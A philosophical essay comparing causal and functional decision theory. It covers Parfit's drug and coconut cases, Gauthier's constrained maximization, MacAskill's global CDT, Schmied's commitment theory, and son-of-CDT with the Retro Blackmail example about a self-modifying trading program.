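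David Gauthier objected that the crazy behavior is useful because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the story to answer him. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards makes a difference to the robber. If the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the act does only harm.

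This version is a problem for FDT's defenders if they want No Self-Effacement to hold without exception, because an FDT agent would take the drug too. Burning the manuscripts is wrong by R_FDT as well as by R_CDT, since the robber's decision depends on the drug and not on what happens to the manuscripts. If a correct criterion could never recommend a state that leads to wrong acts, R_FDT would be false along with R_CDT.

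In Parfit's other, more general case, Satan knows which theory of rationality is best and makes sure that believing it has bad effects by its own standard. No Self-Effacement seems to imply that no theory is correct in Satan's world, since he will interfere with whichever one is. Parfit draws the more natural conclusion that the best theory is still the best, and that the truth about reality is very depressing.

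A defender of FDT can respond by narrowing the principle. She can exclude the robber's victim, because a man in a drugged frenzy is hardly deciding at all. She can also exclude Satan, because he punishes people for what they believe, which makes his problem unfair. The narrower principle is that a correct criterion never implies that a clear-headed agent facing fair problems should adopt a procedure whose outputs fail that criterion. Parfit's examples of the drug and of Satan do not refute this principle, and it still rules out R_CDT. But someone who believes that the stranded driver would act irrationally if he paid will regard his case as a counterexample to the narrower principle too. The principle therefore needs independent support, and the obvious candidate is the idea that rational people should do best when a problem is fair, which causal decision theorists have rejected since Lewis.

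### The comparison with utilitarianism

Garfinkel also doubts No Self-Effacement because few people accept its counterpart in ethics. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, notes that many consequentialists answer the charge of self-defeat by separating the criterion from the procedure. Garfinkel quotes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism for what he takes to be the mainstream view: "Criteria can, thus, be self-effacing without being self-refuting." He asks why people should hold theories of rational choice to a stricter standard.

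One possible answer is that the ethical cases involve human weakness. People miscalculate, run out of time and deceive themselves about what would do the most good. An agent who runs P_CDT makes no such mistakes, since by definition P_CDT outputs only acts that are right by R_CDT. If such an agent still does badly, the fault might seem to lie in the criterion. Parfit himself sets aside cases in which the fault lies in the person rather than the theory, because he follows it incompetently. An example is someone who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and is often wrong.

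But Parfit also describes cases in which nobody makes a mistake. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. Parfit supposes that only her happiness counts toward her self-interest, and that she would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be even worse for her. So Kate knowingly does what is worse for her because of a desire that it would be irrational for her to lose. She can say that she is not irrational, even though it is irrational for her to work so much.

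Parfit makes a similar argument about morality. If everyone were always disposed to do the most good, they would lose much of the happiness that comes from loving particular people and caring about their own work. This could make the world worse even if everyone always chose the best available act. The ethical comparison therefore doesn't depend on cognitive limits.

It also covers harms that come from being predicted. The driver in the desert is stranded because the other man can predict what he will do, and utilitarians lose other people's trust partly because their friends can guess what they would do for the greater good. In a note to his reply to Gauthier, Parfit considers people who break their promises whenever it would benefit them. He says the harm they suffer comes from having this disposition while others can partly detect it, not from breaking the promises.

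The comparison is weaker where the predictor is very good and is predicting only one act. Kate's love of her work doesn't depend on whether she stays up late on one Tuesday, so if she stopped early just that once, she would have a better evening and lose nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't rely on making an exception like that, because the predictor is forecasting whether the agent will make it. A defender of FDT will therefore say that the disposition is useful because it includes leaving the thousand behind, and deny that this act is just a regrettable side effect.

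Parfit discusses a similar point about nuclear deterrence. Gauthier had argued that if a policy of retaliating is rational, the acts it requires can't be irrational. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit sides with Lewis. He says that a policy's success requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts are its "unwelcome side-effects." With an infallible predictor, however, nobody gets the million without taking only box B. The act is necessary in that anyone who was going to take both boxes would have found box B empty, though it doesn't cause box B to be full.

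So the comparison with utilitarianism gives good grounds for rejecting No Self-Effacement as a general truth about criteria. It helps less with Newcomb's problem, because anyone who treats leaving the thousand behind as the same kind of case as Kate's late nights must already think that only an act's causal effects bear on whether it is rational.

### Gauthier's version of the premise

Gauthier tried to supply the missing premise long before FDT. On his theory of "constrained maximization," as Darwall describes it, people should keep mutually beneficial agreements in situations like the prisoner's dilemma and otherwise maximize their own utility. People who accept this theory often do better, because others will make agreements with them. Gauthier concluded that it is the correct theory, not just the one it is rational to believe.

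Parfit answers that this conclusion "needs another premise." Gauthier at first relied on the Self-interest Theory, which implies that people should get themselves to believe his theory if that would benefit them. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with this reply. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe.

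The same reply works against anyone who infers that R_FDT is true because R_CDT recommends giving up P_CDT, but not against Garfinkel's five steps, which use that recommendation only to argue that R_CDT is false. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not establish that R_FDT is true, since some third criterion might be correct.

Gauthier also argued for his view directly, by claiming that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have. Parfit points out that a disposition can be in someone's interests at one time and not at another, and distinguishes three versions of the claim. These versions give different verdicts on the hitchhiker, the coin bet and Bomb, assuming the agent acquired her disposition just for the problem in question.

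| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent has reason to believe that ... | Paying the driver once safe | Paying after losing the coin bet | Taking Left on seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would make her life go better (judged when she acquired it) | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| acquiring it did make her life go better (judged now) | Rational | No support | No support |
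| having it now makes her life go better | No support | No support | No support |

Only the version in the top row supports all of FDT's verdicts. Gauthier once held it but gave it up after Parfit described a case about threats. Two people share a desert island and can read each other perfectly. One has a bomb and enslaves the other with threats, which he always carries out. To escape, the enslaved man makes himself into someone who always ignores threats. The bomber briefly forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The version in the top row implies that it is rational for the other man to refuse and die.

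Gauthier accepted this at first, then retreated to the version in the middle row. Parfit changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The middle version then implies that he should die for the coconut because of a benefit he received long ago. The bottom row's version avoids this, but it gives people no reason to keep a promise once they have gained all they can from being trusted.

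Parfit's coconut case may not trouble a defender of FDT. She already thinks that people should sometimes refuse blackmail even when refusing will ruin them, and she can say that the man's policy was a good one that turned out badly. The case is therefore less effective against her than the drug case, in which FDT itself condemns what the man does. But it does show that she needs the same premise that Gauthier decided he could not defend, even though he had good reason to want it.

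A list of Gauthier's principles in MacIntosh suggests another way to handle the conflict. According to one principle, it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that it will be rational to do it. This is No Self-Effacement applied to intentions. According to another, it is irrational to carry out an intention when one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. This is weaker than Don't Make Things Worse, since it allows the hitchhiker to pay. Together, the two principles imply that a person should not form the conditional intention to pay if she loses the coin bet, because she can foresee that paying would then be irrational. So Gauthier can keep a strict link between intentions and acts, but only by denying that it is rational to form certain intentions that would pay well on average. Neither Garfinkel nor Bensinger would want to deny that forming them is rational.

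### What the intuition is about

Bensinger seemed to turn the principle Don't Make Things Worse against CDT. A CDT agent would choose to replace P_CDT with a procedure that sometimes makes things worse. Bensinger thought that CDT had then lost the feature that made it appealing, and that one might as well switch to FDT. He also observed that following Don't Make Things Worse as a general policy makes things worse.

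Garfinkel accepted both observations about procedures but couldn't see how they led to the conclusion that R_CDT is false. Don't Make Things Worse implies that the new procedure sometimes outputs irrational acts. That counts against R_CDT only if a correct criterion can't recommend such a procedure, and that assumption is No Self-Effacement. An argument that starts from Don't Make Things Worse can't also use No Self-Effacement as a premise, because the two conflict.

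A third participant argued more modestly that Don't Make Things Worse is one of the intuitions that draw people to R_CDT, but that intuitions are probably not precise enough to concern only acts. If this one also covers policies, then CDT violates part of it, and its appeal shouldn't count fully in favor of R_CDT. The participant granted that the intuition still favors R_CDT over R_FDT.

Garfinkel replied by comparing Don't Make Things Worse with the principle that it is not rational to commit to a policy that will sometimes output decisions that definitely make things worse. He finds Don't Make Things Worse very intuitive, but the principle about policies hardly intuitive at all. To cancel the support that R_CDT gets from his intuition, the commenter would need to show that anyone who finds one of these principles compelling should find the other about equally compelling. Garfinkel sees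 no reason to think so, and he uses the pill example to explain why.

The commenter thought this principle about commitment missed the point, and offered two other wordings: that taking a decision that would definitely make things worse is not good policy, or that a rational person would not take such a decision. Both sound about as obvious as Garfinkel's version, at least until one thinks about Newcomb's problem or the prisoner's dilemma. The commenter conceded that the argument would fail if the original intuition had only been about acts in the moment.

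The wording about good policy is false, since both sides agree that the best policy for transparent boxes includes leaving the thousand behind. The wording about a rational person is doubtful because, as Kate illustrates, a person can act irrationally from motives she would be irrational to lose. A causal decision theorist can reply that only the wording about acts survives and was the right one all along. But if an intuition feels equally strong in three forms and at least one of them is false, its strength is weaker evidence for the form that remains. No Self-Effacement is open to the same suspicion. It seems obvious largely because good ways of deciding nearly always lead to good acts in ordinary life, but it is false of the man with the drug.

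## Keeping causal decision theory for acts while choosing other procedures

A causal decision theorist who rejects No Self-Effacement can judge acts by R_CDT and still want to be someone who acts against it. MacAskill recommends this combination near the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He credits the online rationalist community, where FDT has most of its followers, with asking what sort of agent to be and which rules to follow. Academic decision theorists say little about these questions, but he thinks CDT can answer them with its existing formula.

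MacAskill defines global expected utility theory as the view that, for any kind of thing one can evaluate, the right one is the one that maximizes expected utility. Global CDT is the version that uses CDT's kind of expected utility. In his notation, the score of a disposition *D* has the same form as the score of an act:

$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(D) = \sum_i P(S_i \setminus D)\, U(D, S_i)$$

The scores can still favor different things, because a disposition can have effects that no single act has, such as influencing a forecast.

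### Right dispositions and wrong acts

MacAskill's main example is a prisoner's dilemma played for money. He assumes the other player would spend the money badly, so even an altruist has no reason to let her have it. He says that defecting is then the right act, but that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

Suppose that cooperating costs a player $1,000 and gives the other player $3,000. Defecting leaves her $1,000 better off than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Suppose also that she will play once with each of twenty strangers, who can tell from her face whether she is a cooperator and who cooperate only with cooperators. She gains $2,000 from each game, or $40,000 in all, if she is a cooperator, and nothing if she is a defector.

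MacAskill lists several conditions that would make it right for an agent to be a cooperator. She might face repeated dilemmas, her chances to cooperate might depend on whether she has cooperated before, or other people might be able to tell what sort of person she is apart from how she acts in the dilemmas. The last condition most clearly separates the verdict on the act from the verdict on being a cooperator. If defecting today would lose her later chances to cooperate, that loss is an effect of the act, so R_CDT may favor cooperating today as well. But the strangers in the example respond to her face, which a single defection wouldn't change. If she plays only once, against someone who knows nothing about her, Global CDT gives her no reason to be a cooperator.

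MacAskill says that similar points apply to blackmail and to Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, before the blackmailer makes her prediction, the disposition to refuse is better by $100 on average, but once the program is running, paying is the right act.

People sometimes call such refusals "rational irrationality," a label that goes back to Parfit's discussion. MacAskill rejects it because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. He thinks the refusal is irrational but the disposition that produced it is rational. He also mentions a counterpart of rule-consequentialism, on which refusing blackmail could be the right act, but he finds Global CDT more promising.

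### The model from ethics

Global CDT adapts global consequentialism. Ord takes the term "global consequentialism" from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who hold that the right act, the right motives and the right rules are in each case the best ones available. MacAskill's definition of global CDT has the same form, with expected utility in place of value. Shelly Kagan reached a similar view by arguing that neither acts nor rules deserve priority, and he was willing to evaluate even sewer systems and suns by their results. According to Ord, global consequentialism is attractive partly because it lets consequentialists explain why good character and good rules matter while still judging things by their consequences.

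Ord also points out that a thing has results only in a particular role. Teaching a rule, obeying it and mocking it have different results, and the best motives for Jane to have may not be the best for her to aspire to. This matters for Global CDT because "the right disposition" is incomplete unless we say when the agent is to have it. Being a refuser is best before the blackmailer makes her prediction. After the demand arrives, if the agent will never meet another blackmailer, becoming a payer is better by $999,000. At that point the right disposition leads to the right act. MacAskill's two verdicts conflict only if the disposition can still bring benefits, as with the twenty strangers, or if we evaluate it from an earlier time than the act.

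Global consequentialists disagree about whether anything other than acts can be right. Pettit and Smith call motives and rules "right", whereas Parfit and Kagan call them "best" and keep "right" and "ought" for acts. MacAskill's definition of Global CDT follows Pettit and Smith. If he had followed Parfit, Global CDT would add little to R_CDT, because under R_CDT an agent already ought to give herself a beneficial disposition whenever she can.

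Moral philosophers have similar doubts about the original view, global consequentialism. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends it against the charge of inconsistency, but finds it unclear whether it improves on simply stressing that we can assess everything as better or worse. Thornley argues that the usual reasons for applying rightness to things other than acts fail.

### Can anyone follow both verdicts?

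Adams (1976) raises the charge of inconsistency in *Motive Utilitarianism*, and McDougal (2023) examines it in detail in *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*. In Adams's example, Jack is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time and wants only to see as much of it as he can. This motive makes his day much better than if he were always trying to bring about the best outcome. It also keeps him there late into the afternoon, looking at forgettable details, when he would do better to leave and find a good hotel. So the best motive for Jack leads him to do the wrong thing.

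Some philosophers derive a contradiction from cases like this. If Jack ought to have the motive and ought to leave early, then he ought to do both. If he ought to do both, then he can. But someone with that motive will not leave early, so he can't do both. McDougal notes that philosophers have challenged both principles behind this argument. Adams prefers a different objection. Jack could know that staying is wrong and still be content with a motive that makes him stay, since his theory approves of the motive. Adams thinks a person with this attitude isn't taking morality seriously.

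*Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020), a blog post, suggests a principle behind this complaint: a person acts for the right reasons when what moves her is also what makes the act worth doing. The post accepts that global consequentialists must give up this principle.

The conflict is sharper in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Jack might manage to leave the cathedral, but if the predictor is infallible, nobody who sees the million takes both boxes, because that would make the prediction false. An agent with the disposition that Global CDT recommends is therefore certain to do what is wrong according to Global CDT.

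One defense is to accept both verdicts and deny that they compete. *Evaluative Non-Integration* (2008) describes a father whose love for his son is for the best overall, although it sometimes leads him to help his son when he could do more good for strangers. According to the post, it is a mistake to ask whether acts or motives have priority, since each can be assessed by its own consequences. A causal decision theorist can likewise treat what to become on Monday and what to do on Wednesday as separate questions. But the agent can still foresee on Monday that following the verdict about what to become will lead her to violate the verdict about what to do.

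McDougal tries to remove the conflict. If motives don't determine acts, Jack can keep his motive and leave early anyway, so it is his own fault if he stays. If motives do determine acts, he can leave early only if he has a different motive, and losing the better motive would do more harm than leaving early would do good, so leaving early was never the right act. McDougal compares Jack to a mother who is carrying her daughter when her son asks to be picked up too. She could pick him up, but only by first putting down his sister, who would throw a tantrum. Fred Feldman had defended consequentialism by arguing that Jack is unable to leave. McDougal finds this implausible and thinks the defense needs only the claim that leaving would do more harm than good.

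A causal decision theorist can't easily use this defense. Leaving early requires Jack to have a worse motive but doesn't cause him to have it, and McDougal explicitly counts such drawbacks against the act. Suppose a causal decision theorist did the same. Before the forecast, the agent's best remaining course is to become a one-boxer, find the million, and leave the thousand behind. Judged from that moment, leaving the thousand behind is right, as it is under FDT. But McDougal considers only how things can still go from a given time, so once the boxes are filled, taking both is right again. The defense thus replaces a conflict between a disposition and an act with a conflict between two assessments of the same act, made at different times. FDT's defenders and critics already disagree about which of those times matters.

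The causal decision theorist may do better to accept that nobody can satisfy both verdicts. Adams's complaint has less force in decision theory than in ethics, because a moral person is supposed to care about acting rightly, while an agent who only wants money needn't care whether her acts are rational. She should be glad to get a million dollars even if that involves one irrational act. But if she has no reason to care that the act is irrational, one may wonder why anyone should call it irrational.

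### What the word "irrational" adds

In his exchange with Garfinkel, Bensinger said he couldn't see what advantage R_CDT combined with P_FDT was supposed to have over R_FDT combined with P_FDT, or even how the two views differed. He thought it odd to call taking the thousand correct if a better-prepared version of the agent would have left it behind. He was willing to accept an inconvenient truth about rationality if there was one. But if CDT's defenders could say only that its verdict feels right, he thought "rational" was a poor word for that verdict, because the word would express no norm worth following.

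The two views do give different advice to someone who has not yet become the right kind of agent. Suppose a woman who has never thought about predictors walks into the room, sees that both boxes are full, and stops to consider her choice. She should take both according to R_CDT, but only box B according to R_FDT. Bensinger's point is stronger for an agent who already leaves the thousand behind without hesitation, since calling her act irrational doesn't change what she does.

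Demski, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, instead accepts MacAskill's framework and argues that it supports FDT. If one can evaluate anything, he argues, one can evaluate "the output of the algorithm given these inputs." In Bomb, the inputs are what the agent sees and knows when she chooses, and the possible outputs are Left and Right. Demski argues that Left is the best output by both evidential and causal standards. It is the best news about how the agent fares in problems like Bomb, and it causes her to do well in them to the extent that changing the algorithm's output would change what a predictor running the same algorithm does. He is puzzled that MacAskill accepts so much of this outlook yet denies that FDT gets more utility in any sensible sense.

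Demski's focal point is also close to how FDT's defenders describe their own theory. In a comment on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who has written academic papers about FDT, proposed that CDT is right about acts and FDT is right about algorithms. He compared their conflict to that between act and rule utilitarianism. A commenter whom the essay's author addresses as Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, objected that FDT doesn't compare algorithms but treats the algorithm as fixed and evaluates its possible outputs.

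MacAskill has no grounds for denying that outputs can be evaluated, but he can still say that Left is the best output and Right is the best act. Although the agent carries out the output by taking a box, the two evaluations can differ because the output also occurred in the predictor's simulation, whereas the act occurs only once. Someone who reprogrammed the agent before the simulation ran would change both the simulation and the choice. The agent chooses long after the predictor's death, so on a causal view her choice changes nothing in the simulation. Demski has shown that a global theory can include FDT's answer, but he would need a further argument that the agent should follow the best output when it differs from the best act.

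### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied combines the two views differently in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. In his commitment theory, he grants that FDT's strangest choices are irrational and asks "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational."

Schmied starts from the common ground that an agent should commit in advance to refusing a good predictor's blackmail, if she can. He proposes that people make one commitment now that covers all such situations, which is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the "great commitment" and leaves its exact content for later research. He thinks people can make it just by resolving to, much as someone who resolves at night to get up early may do so in the morning without wanting to.

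He then retells Bomb with a glitter bomb in the Right box, which will take hours to clean up, in place of the $100 cost. The agent sees the live bomb in Left and badly wants to take Right, but first she asks what her past self would have committed to. As in the original case, the odds before the prediction favored Left, so she concludes that she would have committed to it. She weeps and reaches for Right, but can't bring herself to betray her past self, and takes Left. She never claims that this is rational, so MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs is no objection to her.

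Schmied hopes the story makes it at least conceivable that a real person would take Left. Some of his readers weren't persuaded. One would give up a few hundred dollars or more to keep a past commitment, but would not burn to death for it. Schmied answers that the limits of what people can commit to are an empirical matter and don't affect which commitment would have been best.

The agent's reason for taking Left in the story is less clear. She says that she would hate herself if she took Right. If she would rather burn than live with having betrayed herself, she is like Schwarz's man who is too proud to give in to blackmail. Taking Left is then what she most wants, and it is right by R_CDT. If she would rather live, the commitment makes her act against her preferences, and "irrational" is a fair description. She needs commitment theory only in this second case.

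Schmied also says that the great commitment is good by definition. That is too strong, because a commitment can't influence a forecast made before it. One of his readers thought that an agent would therefore prefer a narrower commitment, which disregards only what she learns after making it.

### A mugging by coin toss

Schmied has two objections to Global CDT. He thinks FDT's appeal lies in one simple idea, that people should act as they would have committed themselves to act, and that evaluating personalities, rules and dispositions separately obscures it. His more important objection concerns counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tells an agent that he has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he had predicted that she would pay him $100 on tails. It landed tails, and he now asks for the $100. She had never heard of the arrangement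 until now.

The case resembles Vaniver's coin bet, except that the agent never agreed to bet. If Omega's predictions are perfect, the disposition to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, before she knows how the coin landed.

| | Before she learns the result | After she learns that it was tails |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to pay | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Disposed to refuse | $0 | $0 |

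If she had thought about the case in advance, Global CDT would imply, as in blackmail, that she should be someone who pays but that paying is the wrong act. But she learns of the arrangement and the result together, and by then refusing is better both as an act and as a disposition.

A defender of Global CDT might reply that the left-hand column still matters because the coin could have landed heads. Schmied therefore makes the coin deterministic. Suppose Omega looked up a distant digit of pi and counted even as heads and odd as tails. If the digit is odd, heads was never possible. According to Schmied, an agent who considers what she has learned will then give no weight to heads, even when evaluating dispositions rather than acts. A commitment theorist still pays, because she asks what it would have been good to commit to before she knew the digit.

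Determinism makes less difference than this suggests. Expected utility depends on what the agent believes, and someone who doesn't know the digit can reasonably believe it has a 50% chance of being even. In advance, the disposition to pay still has an expected value of $4,950 for her, although it is in fact certain to lose her $100. So Global CDT has a problem only because she didn't foresee the mugging, and a general enough disposition could cover unforeseen muggings. One of Schmied's readers made a similar suggestion about a theory that judges acts by the dispositions behind them. The agent can ask which disposition an ideally rational agent would have adopted with the information she had at some earlier time, even if she never thought of the mugging.

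Global CDT even applies to the great commitment. If making it today has the best expected effects, it is the right commitment, and an agent who has made it will pay a mugger nobody warned her about. She will think her payment irrational, but so will the commitment theorist. A commitment theorist also thinks an agent who never adopted any such disposition should pay, while Global CDT gives her no reason to. That is a failure of Global CDT only if she ought to pay, which a causal decision theorist denies. Schmied adds that commitment theory also does better in this case than FDT as many people understand it, so the objection doesn't favor FDT in general over Global CDT.

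Schmied doesn't ultimately accept commitment theory. He says that it fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics, and that the defenders of theories like FDT are much closer to the truth. The series his essay belongs to, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, treats commitment theory as a starting point and then argues that the metaphysical claims behind those theories are true. He told Easwaran that FDT's defenders hold that the act that looks irrational from where the agent stands is the correct one, which is a much stranger claim than saying that CDT and FDT answer different questions. Schmied thinks they are right about this but haven't properly explained why.

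## Which procedure causal decision theory would choose

People often sum up the hybrid position as "CDT for acts, FDT as procedure," and Bensinger took it this way when he asked what combining R_CDT with P_FDT was supposed to achieve. Garfinkel thought nobody should hold that combination. If R_CDT is true, an agent should adopt the procedure whose adoption would have the best effects, and that is generally not FDT. The two procedures differ in how they treat forecasts that a predictor has already made.

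### Thursday and Saturday

Suppose a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time will study an agent on Friday and then fill an opaque box B or leave it empty. On Sunday, the agent will choose between taking one box and taking two. Before then, she can take a pill that binds her to whichever choice she likes.

If she can take the pill on Thursday, doing so will affect what the predictor finds on Friday. CDT therefore recommends that she make herself a one-boxer, and she would pay up to $979,000 for the chance to do so.

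Now suppose she first hears about this on Saturday. Box B is full with some probability *q*, and nothing she does to herself will change *q*.

| | Installs one-boxing | Installs two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| On Thursday | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| On Saturday | $1,000,000 × *q* | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 |

If she follows CDT on Saturday, she will make herself a two-boxer, or stay one if she already is. She would pay up to $1,000 to stop someone from turning her into a one-boxer.

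An FDT agent would install one-boxing on either day. On Saturday she reasons that the predictor's model of her included what she would do with the pill, so one-boxing is still worth $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that the blackmail victim who already has the letter would not want to switch to CDT for a moment and pay, because if FDT led its followers to find such ways to pay, blackmailers would target them more often.

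A CDT agent would not want to become an FDT agent on Saturday, even though FDT agents usually find the box full, because changing then doesn't put any money in the box. It would help only if the predictor looked at her again and filled the box accordingly.

Sometimes an agent has no chance to choose a decision procedure before the prediction is made. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor who made her forecast before the agent was born. Even if the agent can bind herself at any moment of her life, she can't influence that forecast. By CDT she should therefore take both boxes, and she will probably leave with a thousand dollars.

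### Son-of-CDT

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) work out which procedure a CDT agent would give itself if it could choose any. An agent choosing at time *t* would commit to doing, from then on, whatever causal reasoning at *t* would have favored. This procedure is now called son-of-CDT. It does well in all Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* but still does poorly in those that began before *t*.

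Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The program may modify itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy may modify itself at time 3, and they play at time 4.

If the program binds itself to cooperate at time 1, it causes both players to cooperate and gets 2 instead of 1. If it waits until time 3, it can modify only one of the players. Suppose the other will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 2*p* and defecting earns 2*p* + 1, so the program does not bind itself to cooperate. Its preferences are the same at both times, but at time 3 it can influence only one player instead of two.

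Roughly, son-of-CDT takes into account only correlations that arise after the commitment. The AI Alignment Forum commenter dxu gives the example of two people who discuss decision theory and resolve to follow a better one. If a predictor filled their boxes before the discussion, they will still take both boxes, even if she foresaw exactly how the discussion would end.

The dates are only a rough guide, however, because the commitment must be able to affect the information the predictor uses. If the predictor makes her forecast on Friday but bases it on a brain scan from Wednesday, a pill taken on Thursday comes too late.

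### Retro Blackmail

Few people will meet a predictor who studied them before they were born. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the problem is more serious for a computer program, because anyone who has its original code can put it in a Newcomb-like problem that began in its past.

They start with ordinary blackmail. A program has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher is known to be honest and can predict the program perfectly from its code. The researcher writes a virus that would crash the market and cost the program and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the researcher will stop it only if the program pays $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when confident of payment. As in the earlier blackmail cases, a program that follows CDT would pay once the virus was out, though it would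 have bound itself to refuse if it had known in time.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original code. The program knows this and has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about that chance and has to predict how the program will use it.

| | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher does not |
|---|---|---|
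| Program stays willing to pay | Loses $100 million | Loses nothing |
| Program binds itself to refuse | Loses $150 million | Loses nothing |

The researcher makes the forecast by studying a copy of the old code, which the program can't change by modifying itself now. If the researcher releases the virus with probability *d*, then on a causal view committing to refuse costs the program an extra $50 million × *d*. So the program stays willing to pay. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein add that a program certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid a patch that made it refuse.

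But if the program's original code had led it to bind itself, the researcher could have worked that out and would not have released the virus.

Adopting son-of-CDT earlier wouldn't have helped, because the researcher relies on the code the program started with. The program will therefore always regard the researcher's model of it as beyond its influence, and it would decline the patch even before anyone had stolen the code. dxu concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

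Soares and Fallenstein also consider a version of CDT that chooses whole policies instead of single acts. This agent refuses to pay in the ordinary case, because the best policy chosen before the blackmail includes refusing. It still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the model built from its old code as independent of its choice. To refuse there, the agent must also assume that the model makes the same decision it does, as agents do under FDT.

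Soares and Fallenstein say it is clearly better for the program to bind itself. That is clear if one is comparing programs that started with different code, but a causal decision theorist will say that this program did not choose its original code, and that binding itself can only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. The example is more damaging to MacAskill's claim in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that Global CDT "can get everything we want" without FDT's problems, because Global CDT can't get the researcher to leave this program alone.

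### Whether son-of-CDT is arbitrary

Bensinger thought son-of-CDT combined the faults of CDT and FDT. Its followers sometimes choose acts that make things worse, which CDT never allows. Yet he thought they would still earn less than followers of FDT, because they take both boxes if the prediction came before they committed to the procedure. He also saw no principled reason for that timing to matter.

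Bensinger gives the example of ten people deciding whether to vote. Each can stay home and watch a movie, which is mildly pleasant, or go to the polls, which is worth more but only if all ten go. One of them adopted son-of-CDT when she turned 20. Bensinger says she will count on the others to reason as she does if they came to think alike during the summer after her birthday. She will ignore the fact that they grew up together, had the same teachers and belong to the same species, although these similarities may be equally good evidence of what the others will do.

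Garfinkel doubted that she would take any of these similarities into account, because modifying only herself does not cause anyone else to vote. He is right if the friends merely read the same books that summer. But if she talked them into her way of thinking, her commitment at 20 did influence how they vote, so she had a causal reason to commit to taking their similarity into account. Under CDT, she would therefore commit to considering only her similarity to people whom the commitment influences, because CDT always evaluates a choice by its effects.

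This makes the rule less arbitrary, but it doesn't fully answer Bensinger. By election day she can no longer influence any of her friends' votes, yet she cooperates with some and not others. She can't justify the difference by what she can affect now. Garfinkel would answer that she doesn't need to, because son-of-CDT is only the procedure that R_CDT recommends. He didn't see what was ugly about it, and he didn't think the elegance of a recommended procedure was good evidence about whether the criterion is correct.

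The complaint about earnings depends on how one measures them. Suppose that on Thursday a woman is choosing a decision procedure to use in two of Newcomb's problems. In the old problem, a predictor forecast her action on Wednesday, taking into account which procedure she would adopt on Thursday. In the new one, another predictor will forecast her action on Friday. Both predictors are right 99 percent of the time. The first column gives the total winnings that adopting each procedure would cause. The second gives her total winnings as FDT calculates them, with the Wednesday forecast varying with her choice of procedure.

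| Procedure she adopts on Thursday | Causal measure | FDT's measure |
|---|---|---|
| P_CDT | $1,000,000 × *q* + $12,000 | $22,000 |
| P_FDT | $1,000,000 × *q* + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | $1,000,000 × *q* + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |

Son-of-CDT beats FDT by $1,000 on the causal measure, because she picks up that sum in the old problem, but it loses by $979,000 on FDT's measure. Garfinkel says that son-of-CDT gets the most expected utility by definition if one causally evaluates the decision to adopt it, and that another procedure may get more only if one counts non-causal correlations. Inferring that R_CDT is false because son-of-CDT earns less therefore assumes that the non-causal measure is right. The argument is circular because nobody who accepts R_CDT will grant that assumption.

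Counting the money people take home, as Bensinger proposed, doesn't avoid the problem. In a large population, people who adopt FDT on Thursday would end up richer than people who adopt son-of-CDT, but their old boxes were full before they adopted FDT.

### Theories that would choose themselves

Defenders of FDT also argue that a good theory should recommend itself. Meacham credits Brian Skyrms with observing in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, to which one can apply the method. A theory is self-recommending for an agent if, by the theory's own standard and given her beliefs and preferences, no way of acting is better than the way its followers act. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change what they want or stray from the theory, since any theory might advise them to bind themselves.

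Neither standard theory always passes. EDT fails when Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because before looking, an EDT follower would rather be someone who takes one box whatever she sees. CDT can fail even without a predictor. In a case Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10.

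Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. So Eve gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she follows CDT, she accepts them all and ends up with −9, whereas she would get almost 1 by taking the first hundred and then stopping.

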